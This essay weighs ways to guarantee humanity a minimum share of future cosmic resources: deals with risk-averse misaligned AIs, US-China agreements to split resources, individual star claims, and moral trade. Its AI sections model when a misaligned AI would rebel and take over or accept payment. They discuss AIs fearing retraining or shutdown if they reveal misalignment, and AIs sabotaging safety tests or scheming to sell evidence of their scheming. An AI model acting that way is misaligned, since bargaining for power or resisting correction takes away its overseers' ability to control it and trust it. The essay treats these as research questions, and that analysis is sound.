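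An AI like this would also be strongly averse to very bad outcomes, because its utility is bounded above but not below. It might want to take over to make sure they never happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which the AI could prevent by rebelling successfully or soften if it were paid. If it rebels with a 50% chance of success, there is a 10% chance that it faces the catastrophe with no way to soften it. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of being paid, that chance is 9.8%. Softening a catastrophe is worth nearly as much to the AI as preventing one, so it cooperates.

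This reply is weaker when an instruction would greatly increase a small risk. If the AI cared only about human welfare, it might refuse a plan with huge benefits because of a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

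A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse AIs would deprive humanity of warning shots, because they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that humans could pay an AI for evidence of its own misalignment, which would avoid the damage of a failed takeover. That evidence would probably persuade fewer sceptics than a real attempt. But humans would see failed attempts only if they deployed AIs that thought they had a decent chance of winning, which is a dangerous way to collect evidence.

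Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers would find it easier to train an AI to be risk-averse than to give it good goals. A trainer can calculate the right choice between two gambles, but can't always tell whether an AI has carried out a complicated instruction properly. Many levels of risk aversion would also be good enough. But nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so developers would have to hope that an AI trained to be cautious with small sums would be just as cautious about attempting a takeover.

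### Evidence from current models

Recent models seem to be losing the risk aversion that would lead them to accept a small guaranteed amount over a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and various guaranteed amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, a value the researchers treat as exactly risk-neutral. They think newer models are more consistent because these models more often calculate the expected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to the situation, so greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model risk-neutral. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose.

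These choices may reveal little about what a model would want for itself, just as someone who calculates expected values correctly in an exam may still buy insurance. The gambles in the study also had even odds, while a rebellion might offer a tiny chance of an enormous gain. The researchers warn that the results may not predict how models act when they have real tasks.

Training can change the choices, at least in smaller models. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α at 0.01, and trained four open models to behave as if they were always given such a description. They trained the models on open-ended situations, such as how to allocate a research budget, and kept gambles with stated probabilities for testing. In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and can choose either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000.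 With either gamble, it loses everything if it doesn't win. A risk-neutral agent should choose the second gamble, while an agent with the target level of risk aversion should choose the first, which has the smaller chance of ruin.

Character training made the models substantially more risk-averse, but the results were uneven. When the researchers changed the question format, the best versions of Alibaba's two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Google's Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and failed every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues build on an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues,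 in which caution learned at low stakes carried over partially to astronomical ones. That experiment still used questions about imaginary money, and none of the models had a chance to seize anything.

### What could prevent a deal

Even if a deal would benefit both sides, the people able to negotiate with the AI might have no right to offer what it wants. A company can pay money or provide computing time, but it can't promise a tenth of the galaxies on behalf of humanity. Governments could promise more, though they might be alarmed to find a company negotiating with an AI it knew was misaligned. This problem wouldn't arise with an AI that would settle for $394, since one company could pay that.

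People might also decide that a deal wasn't worth making. Empowering an early AI with cruel aims could be worse than empowering the later AI it would help to stop. And if an AI wanted something trivial, its developers might feel obliged to provide it unconditionally, which would leave them with less to trade.

Current models may not want payment. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering to put its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. That might mean Claude wanted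 someone to listen, or that it was behaving as it thought a reasonable assistant would.

The AI would also have good reasons for doubt. Its developers control almost everything it sees, can train false beliefs into it, and often test it in invented situations. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing that they are misaligned. An AI can't own property or go to court to enforce a contract. Negotiating is also risky for it, because doing so can reveal that it is misaligned, and the company could then retrain it or shut it down. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AIs should be able to hold property and make contracts, because otherwise their only ways to get what they want would be hostile.

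Small, immediate payments would avoid many of these problems. Companies could also adopt a policy of marking genuine offers with a label they never use in tests and compensating AIs they have deceived for the sake of safety. Deferred payment is riskier for the AI, but it needn't be expensive if the AI is risk-averse. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, waiting five years raises the price from $394 to $633.

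Humans would have to trust the AI as well. They could check some of what they bought straight away, such as proof that the AI had sabotaged a safety test. They couldn't easily check whether it had done its best on alignment research, and a promise never to take over would be harder still to verify. An agreement with the AI in one conversation also might not bind other copies of it, or the same system after more training. Badly designed payments could encourage misconduct. As Transformer points out, an AI that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme to produce evidence it could sell.

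A fast takeoff would make these bargains harder. Humans don't need to offer an AI anything for good behavior while they can fully control it, and they can't offer it enough once it is sure that it can take over. Deals are useful between those two stages, and if AI improves quickly enough, that period could end before anyone has built up a record of keeping promises.

### A minimum or most of the endowment

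How much humans could keep in a deal depends on the AI's chance of winning and how easily it is satisfied. The table below uses the same two AIs as before, assuming that they trust humans completely and that fighting destroys nothing.

| AI's chance of a successful takeover | Most that humans could keep with a linear AI | Most that humans could keep with an easily satisfied AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 99.99996% |
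| 99% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 99.9999% | 1 part in a million | 50% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

Humans could turn a 1% chance of keeping the endowment into a guarantee of nearly all of it by promising the easily satisfied AI a tiny share. This would secure both a minimum and a large share for humanity. But the AI would need extraordinary trust in the promise. It would fight if it were 99% sure of winning but only 98% sure of receiving its share.

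A deal with a linear AI only exchanges humans' chance of getting everything for a guaranteed share equal to that chance. People with linear values gain nothing from this, but people who want a guaranteed minimum gain a great deal, because even a millionth of everything is 20,000 galaxies.

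## Agreements to divide future resources among states and people

States competing to build advanced AI face a similar choice. Each could try to win everything, or they could agree in advance that every party will keep a guaranteed share. Such an agreement would determine whether the losers keep anything, and how many governments and people have a say in how to use the rest of the endowment. It wouldn't change how much of the endowment humans control, unless racing makes humans more likely to lose control of AI.

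### A certain half or an even chance of everything

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Fin Moorhouse, works through an example with the US and China. Each holds 10 units of resources today. If they race, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everything, and will end up with 10,000 units. The other will fall to 1 unit. Both think they are equally likely to win.

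Moorhouse assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has 0, so an even chance of each has an expected utility of 2. A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, which makes it the certainty equivalent of the race. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

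If a power's chance of winning is p, the race has an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p) units. The power will accept an even split as long as 4p is no more than log(5,000), or about 3.7, so p can be at most about 92.5%. The same limit applies to the other power, whose chance is 1 − p, so an even split suits both if p is between about 7.5% and 92.5%. Outside that range they can still find a deal that both prefer to racing, but it has to favour the leader.

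| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Left over to divide | Least a linear leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000.5 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 8,000.2 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 9,000.1 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,900.01 |

At even odds, a power with linear utility values the race at 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units, compared with 5,000 from an even split. It is nearly indifferent, and slightly prefers the race only because the example gives the loser 1 unit on top of the winner's 10,000. If its chance of winning rose to 51%, it would want about 5,100 units to give up the race. Two linear powers can gain from a deal only if racing would destroy something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the race ends with AI systems escaping both powers' control and leaving each with 1 unit.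 Each power then has a 40% chance of winning, and the race is worth only about 4,000 units to it. An even split would be much better if the deal removed that danger.

If only one of the powers is linear, it can get most of the benefit of an agreement. At even odds, it needs just over 5,000 units to agree, while its logarithmic rival would accept just over 100, so the linear power could hold out for almost 9,900. A power that mainly wants a minimum may therefore give up a large share for little in return.

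The range of 8% to 92% depends on how badly the loser would do. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, a race at even odds would be worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 3,000 units, and both would prefer an even split only if each had between a 27% and 73% chance of winning. If the winner got all 10^22 stars and the loser got one, the range would widen to between 1.4% and 98.6%. The powers don't have to agree about the odds. With Moorhouse's original numbers, each could be 90% sure that it would win and still prefer an even split.

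Governments may not value resources this way. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them would seem silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. This is plausible for a government that wants its people to be rich and secure, but less so for one that wants to be ahead of its rivals. If two powers each cared only about the difference between their own holdings and their rival's, neither would have a reason to sign an agreement to split resources evenly, because an even split would be worth zero to each, the same as an even chance of winning or losing by 9,999 units.

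### Why the deal has to come first

The agreement is a form of mutual insurance, so the parties have to make it before they know who will win. Once one power knows that it will win, it can expect 10,000 units without an agreement, and the loser has nothing to offer it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore counts agreements to share power among the solutions that people can't leave to a later superintelligence.

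Moorhouse argues that the trailing power would be mistaken to wait in the hope that its chances improve, if both powers have the same information and already take account of everything they know. Their estimate of the odds today is then the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. New information could move the odds closer together or further apart, but the amount left over to divide falls more if the odds move apart than it rises if they move together.

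Suppose the leader has an 80% chance now, and that by next year this will be either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. After each power receives the least it would accept, 8,409 units are left over today. Next year the amount left over will be 879 or 9,688, an average of about 5,280. If the powers always divided this amount evenly, the leader would prefer to wait. It would get 5,790 units in total today, but 9,560 or 5,120 next year, which it values as much as a certain 7,000. The trailing power would get 440 or 4,880 next year, which it values as much as a certain 1,470 or so. Both would therefore do better by agreeing today that the leader gets 7,500 units and the trailing power 2,500.

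In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the essay, one reader suggested that some agents wouldn't need to sign anything in advance. After enough reflection, a winner might decide to share its resources as if it had agreed beforehand to insure against losing. The reader conceded that not everyone with power at the crucial time may reason like this. A government that relied on such reasoning and lost would depend entirely on the winner's character.

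### How rivals could hold each other to it

Two great powers have no higher authority to enforce a deal between them, and the threat of sanctions means little to a power that is about to control everything. Whether a power breaks the deal depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Suppose it holds 5,000 of 10,000 units and would be left with 1 unit if it tried to take everything and failed. With logarithmic utility, it would need a better than 92.5% chance of success to try, while a power with linear utility would need only about 50%. As in bargains with AI systems, parties whose utility isn't linear in resources also need less trust to make a deal. If a power with logarithmic utility had an even chance of winning everything or being left with 1 unit, it would accept an even split instead, even if it saw a 45% chance that its rival would break the deal and leave it with 1 unit.

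The powers could grow at the same pace and answer small violations with proportionate retaliation. This works if each can see what the other is doing, if no single violation is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version for AI, in which states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

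The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its forecasters recommend rather than predict, describes how the two powers might watch each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which explains the scenario, the forecasters think the powers could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that each power could hold kill switches for the other's new computers. Alternatively, the powers could build in third countries, for example the US in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy a data centre without starting a world war.

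Balance is hard to maintain for long. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%, the first will be about nine times as large after ten years. A power might also develop the decisive technology where inspectors never look. Agreements can also lapse. *Introducing Plan A* points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

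The powers could also agree on less at a time. A first treaty could cover only the resources they expect to use within twenty years and commit them to negotiate again near the end of that period. Moorhouse cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But in the second negotiation, the powers would bargain from the positions they held by then. If the leader's chance of winning had risen to 99%, it would demand at least 91% of everything. Both sides would know this from the start, so they might race to strengthen their positions before the deadline, and the first treaty could collapse.

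AI could also let governments make binding commitments. A power could put AI systems in charge of retaliation and program them to carry it out even when it no longer served any purpose, which would make the threat credible beforehand. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system worked on a similar principle, though an AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. A power could even install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. But each power would have to prove to the other that its system works as promised and has no hidden override, and inspectors could miss an override as easily as a secret weapon. An error in such a system could also start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

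The powers could jointly build a military strong enough to stop either of them, run by AI systems bound to the treaty, instead of trusting each other's machines. Nobody has built such a force with humans in charge, because whoever captured it would rule everyone. Moorhouse hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That assumes the builders have solved alignment well enough to trust an AI with overwhelming force, and a partly aligned enforcer would be as dangerous as a victorious rival.

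A deal that covers other galaxies would need some such enforcer, because if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence that keeps permanent military superiority over the colony. It would protect property, prevent astronomical suffering and stop anyone from destroying the universe, but otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves. The superintelligence would need to monitor every large industrial site, and its rules would be hard to correct once the ships had left. If all the copies shared a flaw, every colony would be at risk. Varying their designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The essay would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers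 would apply only these narrow rules.

Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that some mix of these mechanisms could work, though he admits that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange. Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggested two other kinds of agreement. The US and China could jointly build a single superintelligence and give it the aim of doing good, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Or they could agree not to build one until people broadly agree that they know how to do it safely. The second agreement seems easier to reverse if it proves to be a mistake.

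An agreement between two powers guarantees nothing to the rest of the world. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, other countries accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but *Introducing Plan A* calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks middle powers should instead stay as strong as possible during the transition and use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the US or China disempower them. *How to Make the Future Better* argues that guarantees of sovereignty would also reduce other countries' need to race. For a middle power that wants only to survive as a state, a superintelligence's refusal to help disempower it might be a better minimum than a treaty claim on distant galaxies.

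### Minimum claims for individuals

Giving a state a share of future resources doesn't guarantee its citizens any of them, and at present no one can own a star. WHYY's *Who owns the moon?* explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to claim any celestial body, and that individuals can't own one either because there is no government to recognise their claim. The Artemis Accords of 2020 permit countries to extract resources without claiming sovereignty. A University of Surrey press release warns that this could amount to control without formal ownership.

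If governments changed these rules, they might auction stars to private buyers, as the US has done with radio frequencies. People treated the first serious proposal to auction frequencies as a joke, but the first US auction raised more than $600 million. If buyers spent all the world's wealth, about $400 trillion, on the 20 billion reachable galaxies, the average price would be $20,000. A middle-class family could afford a galaxy at that price, but someone with no savings would get nothing. An auction would guarantee a minimum only if everyone also received money to bid with.

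Governments could instead give people equal claims, to about a trillion stars each, but people might not keep them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Hyperinflation had left most people struggling, few knew anything about shares, and most sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

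A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that this would happen with galaxies, since there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The Russian case suggests otherwise, because buyers there could get vouchers for less than they were worth from people who were poor and poorly informed. A society that made everyone comfortable before handing out the claims would be much safer from this than Russia was.

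*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay from July 2026, proposes banning people from selling their claims, using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. It notes that American law already restricts the transfer of Social Security benefits and most pension rights. It also argues that unequal claims would matter even among the rich, because the energy in a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as the energy in one. The essay also proposes allocating space in stages, beginning with everything within a thousand light years, so that later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. One reader replied that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves. The author suggested counting all the clones as one claimant, which would work only if regulators could tell clones from independent people.

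A complete ban on transfers would also prevent deals that people have good reason to want. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each get 100 units if the resources turn out to be large and 10 if they turn out to be small, with equal probability. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Bob then gets 70 or 18, which raises his certainty equivalent from 31.6 units to 35.5. Annie gets 130 or 2, which raises her average from 55 to 66. The deal improves Bob's minimum and Annie's expected share, but it could leave her with almost nothing.

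Moorhouse suggests a cap on how much of their future claim people may stake, perhaps 10%. Annie could then promise Bob only 1 of her 10 units in the bad case. At the same rate of exchange, Bob would promise her 3.75 units in the good case. Her average gain would fall from 11 units to about 1.4, and the gain in Bob's certainty equivalent would fall from 3.9 to 0.9. The cap gives up most of the benefit but ensures that nobody can lose more than a tenth of their claim. This seems a good tradeoff for people who are deciding before they understand what galaxies are worth, and governments could raise the cap later.

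He also suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and letting a later AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. Existing law provides some protection by accident. Courts in common-law countries generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so they probably wouldn't enforce a sale of star claims that no government had issued.

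All of this assumes that claims would survive. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect a superintelligence to honour today's property rights. One reply there was that if companies make AI systems follow the rules they were given, including national law, the present economic order could carry over because nobody would have time to replace it. That is possible, but the minimum would then depend on alignment again.

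### A guaranteed share for an autocracy

The main moral objection to dividing the endowment among states is that some of them are autocracies. If an autocracy settled half of the 10^22 stars at Bostrom's ten billion people per star, 5 × 10^31 people at a time could live under one regime. Loyal AI systems could protect the regime from revolt, and the ruler might never die. The other power would share responsibility for what happened to these people, because the enforcement that kept each power out of the other's galaxies would stop it from rescuing them.

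But refusing to share doesn't remove the danger. If a democracy and an autocracy have even odds of winning a race, the autocracy gets everything half the time. And *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. The table assumes a 20% chance of this, with or without a deal.

| Outcome | Race | Even split |
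|---|---|---|
| No part of the endowment under autocracy | 40% | 0% |
| Half of it under autocracy | 0% | 80% |
| All of it under autocracy | 60% | 20% |
| Expected share under autocracy | 60% | 60% |

The expected number of people living under autocracy is the same with or without the deal. The deal removes a large risk that everyone will live under tyranny, but makes it certain that some people will. Moorhouse favours sharing because a single autocrat could impose their values on everyone, leaving nobody able to escape, and because even two systems allow comparison, healthy competition and exchange between people with different values. Sharing would also reduce the expected number of people under autocracy if having no rivals makes a democracy more likely to turn autocratic.

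Someone who thinks that a small free civilisation provides most of the achievable value should prefer the deal, because it raises the chance of a free society surviving somewhere, from 40% to 80%. Someone with a linear view would be indifferent between the two on these numbers. Someone who most wants to prevent any vast population from living under tyranny might prefer the race, which at least offers a 40% chance of avoiding that outcome.

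The objection is much stronger when the odds are uneven. *Introducing Plan A* says that China has an extra reason to accept an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race. Suppose the democracy has an 80% chance of winning and would certainly stay democratic. An even split would then raise the autocracy's expected share from 20% to 50%. In Moorhouse's example both governments would accept this, but the people who would live under the autocracy have no say. A split of 80% to 20% would avoid the increase. The trailing power should still sign, since it would accept as little as 6.3 units and would get 2,000.

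Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that a surprising number of its early readers expected even a dictator to discover what is good and pursue it. If they are right, the objection is much weaker, but so is the case for dividing power.

A treaty could also limit what anyone may do with their share. The AI Futures Project's scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere. Commenters on *AI 2040* objected that these rules are hard to define and far from sufficient, and that a rule against brainwashing would be even harder to define. One reply was that tolerating each other's ways of life has worked better than religious war, and that settlers would probably not keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. But people could ask their AI systems to keep their beliefs from changing, and a dictator could use the same technology on a whole population.

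A right to leave would help people who already knew they wanted to leave. Giving citizens direct claims on stars would also weaken a ruler, unless the ruler could confiscate those claims. A party outside the autocracy would have to enforce both protections, most plausibly the same joint system that guaranteed the ruler's share.

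## Trade between groups with different values

The owners of the endowment can trade some of what they hold, whatever shares they start with. A group with a small share may then achieve far more than it could without trade, provided the other owners want different things.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes vegetarian food, and his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help. Both think the deal makes the world better.

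### One galaxy and all the others

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to the cosmic endowment. In its example, most people would find a common-sense utopia nearly ideal, while a smaller group are total utilitarians with linear values. The majority keeps the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach.

Suppose the majority starts with 90% of the stars in every galaxy and the utilitarians with 10%. The majority cares only about what fraction of the Milky Way it controls. The utilitarians trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of every other galaxy. The majority goes from 90% of its best outcome to 100%, although it has given away almost all its stars. The utilitarians go from 10% of their best outcome to 99.999999995%, because they lack only one galaxy in 20 billion.

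Groups can also gain from trade if some want resources soon and others are happy to wait, or if some will accept a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled. Even two groups with linear values can gain if they need different materials. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines one faction that wants planets rich in iron and carbon to make paperclips and another that wants starlight to run happy minds, so they can swap planets for stars.

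Trade achieves much less if both groups have linear values and want the same resources for different purposes. Transferring a star then adds as much to one side's total as it takes from the other's. Both can gain only from a hybrid good, which serves both sets of values. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create beings who have both. Tomasik describes animal welfarists who want to end the suffering of wild animals and ecologists who want to preserve ecosystems. If each side is equally likely to win control, each can expect 50 points out of 100. If they agreed to remove the animals that ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and to keep some of every species, each side might get 60 for certain.

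A minority gains less from such a compromise. Suppose a hybrid good achieves 60% of the ideal on both views, and the minority again starts with 10%. The majority would devote at most a quarter of the endowment to the hybrid and keep the rest for itself, which leaves it with the 90% it had before (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75). The minority then gets 15% (0.25 × 0.6).

| What the majority wants | Minority's value before trade | Minority's value after the best deal it could get |
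|---|---|---|
| Only the Milky Way | 10% | Almost 100% |
| The same resources, with a 60% hybrid available | 10% | 15% |
| The same resources, with no hybrid | 10% | 10% |

As Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out, two linear groups with half the resources each can at most double their value, however good the hybrid is. A hundredfold gain would need something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist. Trade may even be harder between groups with similar values than between groups with nothing in common. If two religions both want to fill galaxies with worship but each forbids worshipping the other's god, no hybrid will satisfy them both, but either could probably trade with an environmentalist.

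### What trade requires

Trade can produce a good future only if someone with a share cares about what is actually good. Suppose one person in a thousand does. Ten rulers picked at random would have about a 1% chance of including such a person. If power were instead shared among ten billion people, ten million of them would care about what is good, and each would have something to trade. Concentrated power is therefore a serious obstacle, even if the people who hold it are no worse than anyone else.

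The other owners also have to allow the exchange. A majority could ban the uses of resources that a minority values most, perhaps without caring much about those uses itself. Forethought compares this to most rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Bans may be more likely when one side of a deal is much richer than the other. *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets* (Hild and Schmidhäuser, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,073 people that inequality between buyer and seller made third parties 21% more willing to prevent the kind of deal that many people find repugnant.

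Still, people seem fairly open to moral trade. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to their political party while someone else was about to give $100 to the opposing one. When asked whether they would agree that both should instead give the money to a charity they both supported, such as a children's hospital, 86% said yes. When the donations were for and against abortion rights, 73% agreed. In the last days before the 2024 presidential election, 83% of self-described Democrats and Republicans accepted a similar deal over party donations, including 78% of the strong partisans among them. The money was imaginary, however. People with stronger views were less willing to trade, and so were people who were told that members of Congress trade votes, though Pelc had expected this information to make them more willing.

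The most common worry among Pelc's respondents was that the other person wouldn't keep the deal. Victoria has to trust that Paul has given up meat and that he wasn't about to do so anyway. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts iron-clad, which would prevent cheating. But people might still be able to hide what they would have done without a contract, so the owner of a distant galaxy could pretend to want it in order to raise the price. Ord adds that a person who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping others will pay them to stop.

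Distance makes enforcement even harder, so Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide the endowment before the first ships leave. Otherwise, each galaxy would need a mix of factions strong enough to keep one another in check.

### Whether wealth would make people altruistic

Trade would matter less if nearly everyone used most of their share to do good. The earlier example of a person with a trillion stars suggests that they might. That person's selfish wants are soon met, so they would spend almost everything else on moral goods even if their concern for those goods were very weak.

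Today's billionaires offer a rough test. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Forethought estimates that they give away $40–50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This assumes that billionaires gave a quarter of the $190 billion donated in 2022 by everyone with more than $30 million, because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. Within rich countries, the share of income that people give hardly rises with wealth and may fall.

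But billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and giving may make up 20–50% of what they spend, which fits the argument better. Some may also intend to give later, and none is anywhere near as rich as the owner of a trillion stars. Most people's selfish wants may run out at some level of wealth, but we can't tell from these figures whether that level is in the billions of dollars or above a billion stars.

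The larger difficulty is that some selfish or mistaken wants have no limit, like the wish to collect galaxies. Patience doesn't clearly favour altruists either. People who care about the distant future save more, so their share of wealth tends to grow, but so does the share of anyone who patiently pursues a selfish or mistaken goal. And if the owners settle the most important questions early, patient savers won't have time to increase their share first.

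Abundance could make moral trade harder. People who want only a comfortable life have little use for distant galaxies and might sell them cheaply. But once they are rich enough to have everything else, they may start to want the galaxies too, and compete with the altruists who hoped to buy them.

### Goods that nobody would fund alone

Rivals with linear values can gain a great deal from trade if they also share a weaker interest. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with something all of them value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't care about other people's copies. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gives up one galaxy worth 1,000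 and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each, which is a thousandfold gain.

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. A moral public good is one that people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles, in which the nobles receive 90% of the income. A dollar does a peasant about 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. So to a noble, giving a dollar away is worth only a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar they lost.

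Forethought also works through a case with ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g, where x is what they spend on their own basic needs, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is the total everyone spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
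| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Each person has a utility of 260 when they all decide separately and 505 when they decide together. But a person who kept buying copies while everyone else paid for the shared good would have about 755. Everyone would therefore like to leave the others to pay, and if enough people keep buying copies instead, nobody gets the shared good.

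If people value copies of themselves five billion times as much as a shared good, funding that good jointly is worthwhile only if more than five billion people take part. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. A dictator would have nobody to share the cost with, so Forethought favours spreading power widely, together with a government that can tax people to pay for what they vote for.

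Voluntary contracts would be more attractive than taxes, since nobody would have to pay for things they don't value. One kind commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, a single refusal defeats it. If it requires 90%, each person can hope to be among the 10% who get the benefit for nothing, and in a large population one signature almost never decides the result. With advanced technology, people might also avoid paying by altering their own minds to stop caring about the shared good. The contract's designers would then have no reason to include them. Forethought has found no voluntary scheme that reliably solves these problems.

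Spreading power among people who can't coordinate can reduce how much goes to a shared good. Suppose each person's utility is √x + g/1,000,000, where x is the number of stars they use for themselves and g is the number that anyone devotes to the shared good. A dictator with all 10^22 stars would keep 250 billion and devote the rest to the shared good. Ten billion people with a trillion stars each would also keep 250 billion each, which adds up to a quarter of all the stars. If they coordinated, they would keep almost nothing. If people instead give a fixed fraction of what they have, however much good it does, neither coordination nor the distribution of power changes the total given.

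The value of joint funding also depends on what people agree to fund. Voters might choose to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as empty nature reserves. They might also prefer to pool funds in smaller groups. A nationalist who values a national project 100 times as much as a universal one would do ten times better by pooling funds with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

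Forethought suggests a more speculative route called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason alike, one agent's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that the others will fund it too, even if they can never communicate. Refusing would be evidence that the others refuse as well, so nobody could expect to free-ride, and even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. This works only for agents who accept that kind of reasoning, which many philosophers reject.

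### Threats

Knowing what other people value also makes it possible to threaten them. Suppose Bob cares greatly about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. Alice commits to using one star to make animals suffer unless Bob gives her 50 stars. If Bob thinks a star's worth of suffering is as bad as 100 stars' worth of good things are good, he loses less by giving her the 50 stars, but he still ends up worse off than if they had never met.

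Iron-clad contracts would make trade reliable, but they could also make threats credible. If Alice has misjudged Bob and he refuses, she may carry out her threat because she has bound herself to do so.

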